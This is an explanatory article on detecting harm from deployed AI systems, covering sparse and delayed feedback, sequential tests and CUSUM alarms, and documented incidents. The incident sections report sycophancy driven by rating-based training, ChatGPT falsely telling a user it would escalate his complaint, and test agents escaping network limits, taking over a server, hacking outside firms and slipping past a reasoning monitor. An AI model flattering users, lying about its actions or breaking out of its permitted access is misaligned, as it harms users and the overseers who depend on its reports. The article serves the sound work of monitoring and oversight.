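# Detecting harm from deployed AI systems when feedback is late, rare or pooled

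## Why harms from a deployed AI system are hard to notice

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring what an AI system does once people are using it, what users do with it and, with more difficulty, what happens to them afterwards. Developers also test systems before release, but under controlled conditions, and some harms appear only when millions of people bring their own problems to the product. The aim of monitoring for harm is to notice quickly when a system starts to hurt people more often, for instance after an update, so that someone can investigate and, if necessary, undo the change.

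Evidence of harm can be late, as when someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and falls ill a month later. It can be rare, because most people who suffer a harm never tell the company. It can also be pooled, visible only as a shift in a total such as a city's emergency admissions, with no single case that anyone could trace to the software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards institute NIST that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, describes all three problems. After release, confirmation that an output was right or wrong often comes late, is expensive to obtain, or never comes.

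### What reaches the developer

Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but few people press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google software developers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%.

A rating also measures whether the user liked the answer, not whether the answer did any damage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who watched only the ratings could mistake an increase in this kind of harm for an improvement.

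Written complaints and support tickets carry more detail, but users can't always find a way to send them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that eight had no feedback channel for their AI features. The multiple-choice forms always offered categories such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes offered harm, bias or offensive content. When the researchers gave eBay users an imaginary problem to report, some of those with a serious problem skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for a "report" menu or customer support. So reports of the worst harms may well go to a different queue from the ratings, where a different team reads them. Pop-up surveys may not catch these harms either, since a participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore them, or only unhappy users to answer.

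A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that reads conversations and flags those that fit a description, such as "the assistant endorses a delusion". It can run on every conversation within minutes, but it flags the assistant's behaviour rather than harm to the user. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) says that finding out which patterns of flags from its own detectors predict harm would take long-term study of users. A flag is therefore a proxy signal, a fast measurement that stands in for a harm someone confirms later, if at all. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem. Their classifiers made mistakes and assessed each conversation in isolation, so they could not detect regret that a user felt a week later or voiced to somebody else. Most of the users who had visibly acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs, and people in that position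 don't complain.

The remaining evidence comes from outside the company.

- **Social media posts.** *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts public posts about AI harms automatically and can pick up a new problem well before formal incident records do. The delay then depends on when the people affected decide to speak.
- **Press reports.** *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, from databases that rely mostly on news, legal and regulatory sources. Such records favour acute and alarming events. Dependency, or slow damage to a child's emotional balance, rarely produces a single event that a journalist could report.
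- **Lawsuits.** These tend to come later still, as with the wrongful-death suits that followed the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots.
- **Official records.** US rules oblige certain companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, which makes coverage far better than in the press. But as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, first reports can be incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. Health records have another weakness: a hospital notes the diagnosis and seldom the patient's chat history.

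No single organisation holds all the information needed to notice harm from a deployed AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available information into data on how a model is integrated and used, data from the applications built on it, and data on impacts and incidents. A company that sells access to its model may see little of what happens inside its customers' applications, and its customers may see little of the model.

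### An assistant with two reports a week

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a week, and its developer receives an average of two reports a week of one serious harm, such as a user being hospitalized after following the assistant's advice on medication. If an update doubles that average to four, how soon could anyone know?

The question needs some vocabulary. The 10 million conversations are the *exposure*, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as the opportunity for harm to occur. Two reports a week is the *background rate*, the rate at which the harm would occur, or people would report it, without the change that the developer is watching for. The *relative risk* is the rate of harm in one period or group divided by the rate in another, here 2. The *reporting fraction* is the share of harmful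 events that anyone reports. Together they give the expected number of reports:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per conversation} \times \text{reporting fraction}$$

Nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of people harmed by chatbots report it, but there is one for drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions never reached the official reporting system, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. If 6% of harmed chatbot users report, two reports a week would mean about 33 people were harmed, or one in 300,000 conversations for a system that handles 10 million a week. If under-reporting were 82% or 98% instead, the same two reports would mean about 11 or 100 people were harmed.

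The formula also shows why a doubling of reports is ambiguous. The number of users could have doubled, or a news story could have raised the reporting fraction from 6% to 12%. Mengesha and colleagues mainly object to raw incident counts for this reason, since the counts mix willingness to report, scale of use and harm per use. In the example, the number of users and the reporting fraction stay fixed, so the update alone caused the increase. A real developer would have to establish that neither had changed before drawing the same conclusion.

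An *alarm* is the moment a monitoring rule signals that harm has risen and someone should investigate. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) writes it as the first time $t$ at which a running statistic $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. A *false alarm* is an alarm when the true rate of harm has not risen. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real rise of a given size.

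A simple rule that raises an alarm in any week with five or more reports shows the trade-off between false alarms and power. If reports arrive independently at an average of $\lambda$ per week, the probability of exactly $k$ reports in a week is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$ (the Poisson distribution). With the old average of two, the count reaches five in about 5% of weeks, which is the false-alarm rate. With the new average of four, it reaches five in 37% of weeks, which is the power of a single week's check. Raising the threshold to seven cuts false alarms to about 0.5% of weeks and power to 11%. About a quarter of the weeks after the update will have two reports or fewer and look normal.

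*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of the rise and the alarm. At a 6% reporting fraction, each week of delay means about 33 more people are harmed. Part of the delay comes from the alarm rule and part from the *reporting lag*, the time between a harmful event and its appearance in the data. If reports take six weeks to arrive, the counts in the first weeks after the update still describe the old version, whatever the alarm threshold. Evidence may also be deleted during the delay. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study past trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period.

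### What the absence of reports proves

Developers often have no cases at all to look at, particularly before release, and it is tempting to read zero as safe. Drug researchers use a simple formula to see how much zero rules out. If each of $n$ independent trials carries a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

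Under the rule of three, a rate of up to about $3/n$ remains plausible at 95% confidence after no events in $n$ trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. The result is an upper limit, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when regulators use the rule to label side effects, some can seem more frequent than they are.

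A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations without seeing a particular harm can conclude, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations. If the assistant has 10 million conversations a week, that still allows up to 3,000 cases a week. If a harm occurs once in 300,000 conversations, the developer would need about 900,000 realistic tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a reliable way to recognise the harm in each test.

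The same arithmetic applies to a week without reports after release. If 10 million conversations in a week produce no reports, the average could still be as high as three reports a week. If 6% of harmed people report, that would mean up to 50 people harmed each week. Before the update, the assistant in the example would have had no reports in about one week in seven.

### Why weekly checks break an ordinary test

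The usual standard in statistics is a 5% test, which has a 5% chance of declaring a change when nothing has changed. That rate applies to a single look at the data, but a monitoring team looks every week, so its overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%.

If each look uses only that week's new data, the risk of a false alarm grows quickly. Over 52 weeks, the team has a $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm and should expect two or three. If each look instead uses all the data so far, the risk grows more slowly, because consecutive looks share most of their data and their results tend to agree. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the risk in this second case for trials that compare two equally good treatments.

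| Number of 5% tests | At least one false alarm, new data each time | At least one false alarm, accumulating data (Pocock) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The percentages in the right-hand column can keep rising toward 100%. A running average of pure noise keeps fluctuating, and given enough time it will cross any fixed significance threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that someone who checks an online experiment continuously and stops at the first "significant" result will always find one with unlimited data.

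In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 teams had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Nearly fifty years later, *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among product teams that run online experiments.

Pocock's remedy was a stricter threshold for each look. Ten looks at about the 1% level carry roughly the same total risk of a false alarm as a single look at 5%. The team must decide the number of looks in advance, which suits a trial with a planned end. But an assistant may stay in use for years with no planned last look. That is the reason to use sequential tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a set limit however often someone checks.

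### Where to look, and what divides the answers

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to catch such a rise, and they start from different data.

- **The developer's own logs.** Xie treats a deployed language model as a process to monitor, like a production line: choose a score, learn its normal behaviour, and let a sequential rule raise the alarm.
- **Complaints.** Drug regulators search their files for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product, and a developer could search its support tickets in the same way.
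- **Differences between users.** *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for channels that collect and pool individual reports of harm about a specific system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tests such reports for groups of people who report harm too often.
- **Expected rates.** Vaccine safety teams ask how many cases would have occurred anyway, and compare that number with the cases they observe.
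- **Incident counts read by experts.** Mengesha and colleagues, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), work from public records across the industry and set them against estimates of exposure.

A developer could use all of these at once. The disagreements are over two questions about how much to trust an alarm.

One difficulty is that late data delay a test for harm. Pocock worked through a lymphoma trial in which doctors needed about three months to see whether a tumour had shrunk. This delay moved the first analysis from January to April, while new patients kept entering the trial. The outcomes of an AI system can take as long to appear, and the developer may have changed the product by then. It is open to dispute whether testing fast proxy signals is better than testing slow confirmed harms, and whether a sequential test's guarantees still hold when the records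 behind it change.

The team must also decide how many false alarms to accept. A lower alarm threshold detects a real rise in harm sooner, but it also causes more investigations that find nothing and may lead the team to withdraw good updates. In the assistant example, an extra month's delay means about 130 more people harmed if the 6% figure holds. The team can't decide from statistics alone how many fruitless investigations to accept to prevent that harm.

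## How harms from chatbots and AI agents have come to light

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several episodes from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to date the warnings. OpenAI withdrew a bad ChatGPT update within days but took months to start searching for mental-health crises among its users. Anthropic found one break-in by its own model about seven months after it happened. Neither company describes any of these warnings as coming from a statistical test on the rate of harm, so it is unclear whether such a test would have been faster.

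### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

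Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on prepared questions, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. Those results were good too, but some of the employees who tried the model by hand thought it felt "slightly off". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. It reports that users given the new model in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day, while the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and opened a Slack channel about the problem. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy, and the company gave the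 favourable test results more weight than its testers' impressions when it decided to release the update.

Those numbers were weak evidence because the A/B test measured the model with the same kind of ratings OpenAI had used to train it. In training, a model learns to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and for this update OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained this way will tend to do well on a test that counts thumbs-up, even if it earns them by flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May also described the new signal, the testers' doubts and the decision to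 release anyway.

Users complained at once that the new version of ChatGPT kept giving them unearned praise. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So the first fix came three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete about two days later.

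Complaints led OpenAI to undo its April change to ChatGPT, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

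### Mental-health crises among ChatGPT users

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. That month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested having ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't pursue the idea for months.

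In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material on ChatGPT, but they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore could not tell whether the people who emailed were isolated cases or a small part of a large group.

OpenAI's systems may have held more evidence than anyone was reading. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued in August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit quoted his chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If the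 allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger, and the failure was in what happened afterward.

In another case, a user tried to complain and failed. For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later went through more than a million words of the transcripts. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This analysis came months afterwards, so it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw such flags at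 the time, but it does suggest that software could have recognised the pattern.

In August, as part of its response, OpenAI released GPT-5, a new default model that validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. After the Raine lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. By then, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

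#### How common such conversations are

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how often worrying signs appear in real conversations. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these signs and asked outside clinicians to review them. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure that Hill and Valentino-DeVries give.

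| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low rates.

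A classifier's mistakes can more than double the measured rate of a rare problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured rate is 0.16% when the true rate is 0.07%. If engineers then halve the rate of wrong flags to 0.05%, the measured rate drops to 0.11% even though the users haven't changed. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Anyone who bases an alarm on these rates must keep the classifier fixed or correct for each change to it.

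The estimates also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because some of these people would have been psychotic or suicidal without it. OpenAI's measurements of the model's replies come closer to measuring that harm. It estimates that its latest update cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms and about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Human judgement limits the precision of these measurements too. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

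Flagging a conversation is of little use unless someone follows it up in time. In August 2025, OpenAI said that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through.

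Complaints also continued to come through the courts. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026. That month, Florida's attorney general sued the company over two shootings, and a Canadian woman sued it over her daughter's suicide. OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support.

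### AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own by running programs and using other tools. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents all happened in tests of how well a model could hack, with the safeguards that protect public products switched off, so they do not show how often agents in everyday use do such things. They matter here because the companies' own logs held the evidence for weeks or months.

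OpenAI's case began in its training runs, with an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

- 12 May: An agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board.
- 26 May: Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
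- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- 5 July: After the server crashed, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again by a different route.
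- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers.
- 19 July: A security alert about unusual use of credentials started a new investigation. The next day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, about eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents doing something they shouldn't. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

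OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each test, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review. Anthropic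 could reach two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The July search also missed an incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs the search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

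Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The model had deliberately been given internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

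### Whether a statistical alarm would have come sooner

| Case | Earliest known warning | What led to action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Staff testers' doubts, before release | User complaints and internal monitoring | 3 days from release to first fix |
| Mental-health crises | Emails to executives and a study of heavy users, March 2025 | Emails, online reports and research, later a lawsuit | About 5 months from the emails to GPT-5 |
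| OpenAI's agents | A team's observation, late May 2026 | Security alert on 19 July | About 8 weeks from the observation |
| Anthropic's agents | None that anyone noticed | Search of old logs after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 7 months from the break-ins |

For the GPT-4o update, a statistical test could probably have raised an alarm before release, if OpenAI had measured sycophancy. Suppose a classifier had flagged 5% of the old model's conversations as sycophantic and 6% of the new one's. To detect a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5% test and 80% power, each group needs about

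$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

conversations, each from a different user. Here that comes to about 8,000, a tiny number for a product with 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI did run a statistical comparison, and it favoured the bad model because it measured what users liked. More data or a cleverer test on the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Even a good sycophancy classifier would have compared the April model with the March one, which was already too flattering, and so might have understated the problem.

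Chance variation would hardly have mattered in detecting the mental-health crises. If 0.15% of 500 million weekly users had shown signs of suicidal planning in early 2025, a classifier that caught them all would have flagged 750,000 people a week. Random variation in a count that large is about 900, so even a 1% rise (7,500 people) would stand out within a week. But such a rise could also come from a change in the classifier, a news story or an influx of younger users. Testing the share of ChatGPT's replies that fall short in these conversations would be more informative, because a model update can directly change that share. It is impossible to say whether such a test would have raised an alarm before the emails arrived in March, because OpenAI's October post has no comparable figures for the months before.

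Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, far too few to detect break-ins by watching for a trend in their rate. A test environment without internet access should make no outside connections, so a single one justifies an alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Searching the text of transcripts is a much cruder method, and it left 9.2 million that needed a second look.

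Alerts went off at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, so a faster alarm would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when the company reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe its infrastructure had both become more frequent during a training run. A test for a rising rate might have caught this before July. But OpenAI did the review with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident, and the version it had in May might have missed the rise.

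Anthropic also tested newer monitors on its old incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it completes, caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI upload, the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and found no real harm.

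## Testing a developer's own logs continuously

A company that runs an assistant already has the conversations, the ratings, the classifier flags and the date of every update. It also knows exposure exactly, whereas drug regulators and outside researchers have to estimate it. The case for sequential tests is that a team can check this data every hour, keep to a known limit on false alarms, and get an alarm without waiting for a journalist or a lawsuit. The team can also plan its response in advance. Xie suggests that an alarm should trigger an audit, a human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of one feature.

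The basic method dates from the Second World War. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out how to decide between two explanations while the data are still coming in. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, his test considerably reduces the average number of observations needed.

### Adding up evidence week by week

In the assistant example, one explanation is that reports still arrive at an average of two a week, and the other is that the update has raised the average to four. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a week's count under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first. For $x$ reports it is

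$$\frac{e^{-4}\,4^x/x!}{e^{-2}\,2^x/x!} = 2^x e^{-2}.$$

A week with five reports is 4.3 times as probable if the rate has doubled. A week with one report is only 0.27 times as probable. The ratios of independent weeks multiply, so their logarithms add, and each week contributes a step of

$$x\ln 2 - 2.$$

Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of these steps. It stops and accepts the doubling if the total reaches an upper threshold, or the old rate if the total falls to a lower one. A monitoring team has no reason to stop while the rate appears unchanged, so it can drop the lower threshold. With an upper threshold of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, the test raises an alarm once the reports so far are at least 20 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one.

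The total changes by an average of $2\ln 2 - 2 = -0.61$ a week before the doubling and $4\ln 2 - 2 = +0.77$ a week after it. At the later rate, it reaches 3.0 in about $3.0/0.77 \approx 4$ weeks. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives a general form of this division, in which the expected time to an alarm is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/I$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm and $I$ is the average step when the change is real.

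If a tenth as many reports came in (0.2 a week, rising to 0.4), the average step would shrink to 0.077 and the alarm would take about 39 weeks. Either way, the alarm needs about 16 reports, so checking more often wouldn't help, because it wouldn't produce more of them. If reports are scarce because only 0.6% of harmed people complain, about 1,300 additional people would be harmed during those 39 weeks, compared with about 130 in four weeks if 6% complained.

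The biggest advantage of a developer's own logs is speed of detection. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 conversations a week for dangerous medication advice. If flags arrive evenly through the week and their rate doubles, the same calculation gives a delay of about 40 minutes. A 10% rise would take about two days to detect. But the flags are a proxy signal, so fast detection is useful only if a rise in flags usually means a rise in harm.

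### Why a bet limits false alarms

A threshold of 20 keeps false alarms to 1 in 20 however often someone looks. This is easiest to see by imagining a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets every week against the claim that nothing has changed. If $x$ reports arrive in a week, the gambler's money is multiplied by $2^x e^{-2}$. When the rate is still two a week, the average of that multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair and no rule for when to stop can give the gambler more than one dollar on average.

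Now let the gambler stop on reaching 20 dollars. If the chance of ever getting there were above 1 in 20, the average winnings would exceed one dollar, which fair bets rule out. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality. If $E_t$ is the gambler's wealth at time $t$ and nothing has changed, then

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

An e-process is any running measure of evidence that, like this wealth, is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing is wrong. Its value at any moment measures the strength of the evidence so far against "nothing has changed", and the team doesn't have to decide in advance when to look or stop. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, restates a proof that any sequential test with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is equivalent to a threshold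 on some e-process.

E-processes differ in how fast they grow when harm has risen. If the distributions before and after the change are both known, the likelihood ratio grows fastest on average, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *E-valuator*. Developers seldom know the distribution after the change. If the team designs its bet for a doubling of reports, but the update raises them by only half, from two a week to three, the average step is 0.08 and the alarm takes about 38 weeks.

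The gambler can hedge by splitting the dollar equally among bets on a 50% rise, a doubling and a quadrupling. One of the three bets must then reach 60 times its stake to bring the total to 20 dollars on its own. Hedging delays the alarm for a doubling from about four weeks to five, but brings the alarm for a 50% rise forward from 38 weeks to 19. The added delay is small because it depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Vaccine monitors use a different solution, MaxSPRT, which fits the size of the rise to the data.

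### Starting again every week

Wald's test assumes that any change was there from the start. If an assistant runs normally for a year before a bad update, the total falls by 0.61 a week, to about −32. After the update, the total takes about 45 weeks to climb to 3.0.

The British statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). Whenever the total falls below zero, it restarts from zero:

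$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t\ln 2 - 2).$$

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, explains that this amounts to testing every possible start date at once and keeping the most suspicious one. In the made-up run below, the update comes after week 4.

| Week | Reports | Step | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.31 | −1.92 | 0 |
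| 3 | 3 | +0.08 | −1.84 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.31 | −3.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.77 | −2.38 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.08 | −2.30 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 5 | +1.47 | −0.83 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 5 | +1.47 | +0.64 | 3.78 (alarm) |

No week in this run has an extraordinary number of reports. The alarm comes from four weeks that are all somewhat high.

A rule that can always restart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the usual measure is the average run length, the average time before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Page used it to judge his rule, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). The next table compares the CUSUM with rules that use only the latest week's data, such as the five-report rule from the introduction. All the figures follow from the Poisson formula.

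| Rule | Average run length | Average time to an alarm after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more reports in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 or more | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 7 or more | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold $\ln 20$ | about 110 weeks | 4.6 weeks |

The CUSUM takes 4.6 weeks, rather than the 3.9 given by simple division, which assumes that the score lands exactly on the threshold. In practice, the score usually jumps past it. The CUSUM is about as fast as the six-report rule and runs nearly twice as long between false alarms. This is a modest gain, and the six-report rule is still a reasonable choice for a team with two reports a week and no statistician. If the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo recount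 in *E-detectors* (2022).

### Two ways to limit false alarms

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than requiring a long average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. If the limit is 5%, an assistant that never gets worse has at least a 95% chance of running forever without an alarm. A test with an average run length of ten years will eventually raise a false alarm on the same assistant.

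An average run length can also make a bad rule look good. A rule that has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm in the first week, and otherwise runs for 20 years before raising one, has an average run length of about two years.

Shin and colleagues introduced a class of rules, e-detectors, whose false alarms can't bunch up at the start in this way. Suppose that a new gambler with one dollar joins every week, and each of them bets against "nothing has changed" from that week on. If nothing has changed, their combined wealth after $t$ weeks is at most $t$ dollars on average. An alarm at $b$ dollars therefore has an average run length of at least $b$ weeks. (CUSUM follows the richest gambler instead of the total, so its alarms come no sooner.) Ramdas shows that these rules also satisfy

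$$P(\text{false alarm by week } t) \le t/b.$$

With $b = 520$ weeks, or ten years, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten weeks is at most 2%. The CUSUM threshold for that guarantee is $\ln 520 \approx 6.3$. Raising the guarantee from 20 weeks to ten years lengthens the delay in detecting a doubling from about four weeks to eight.

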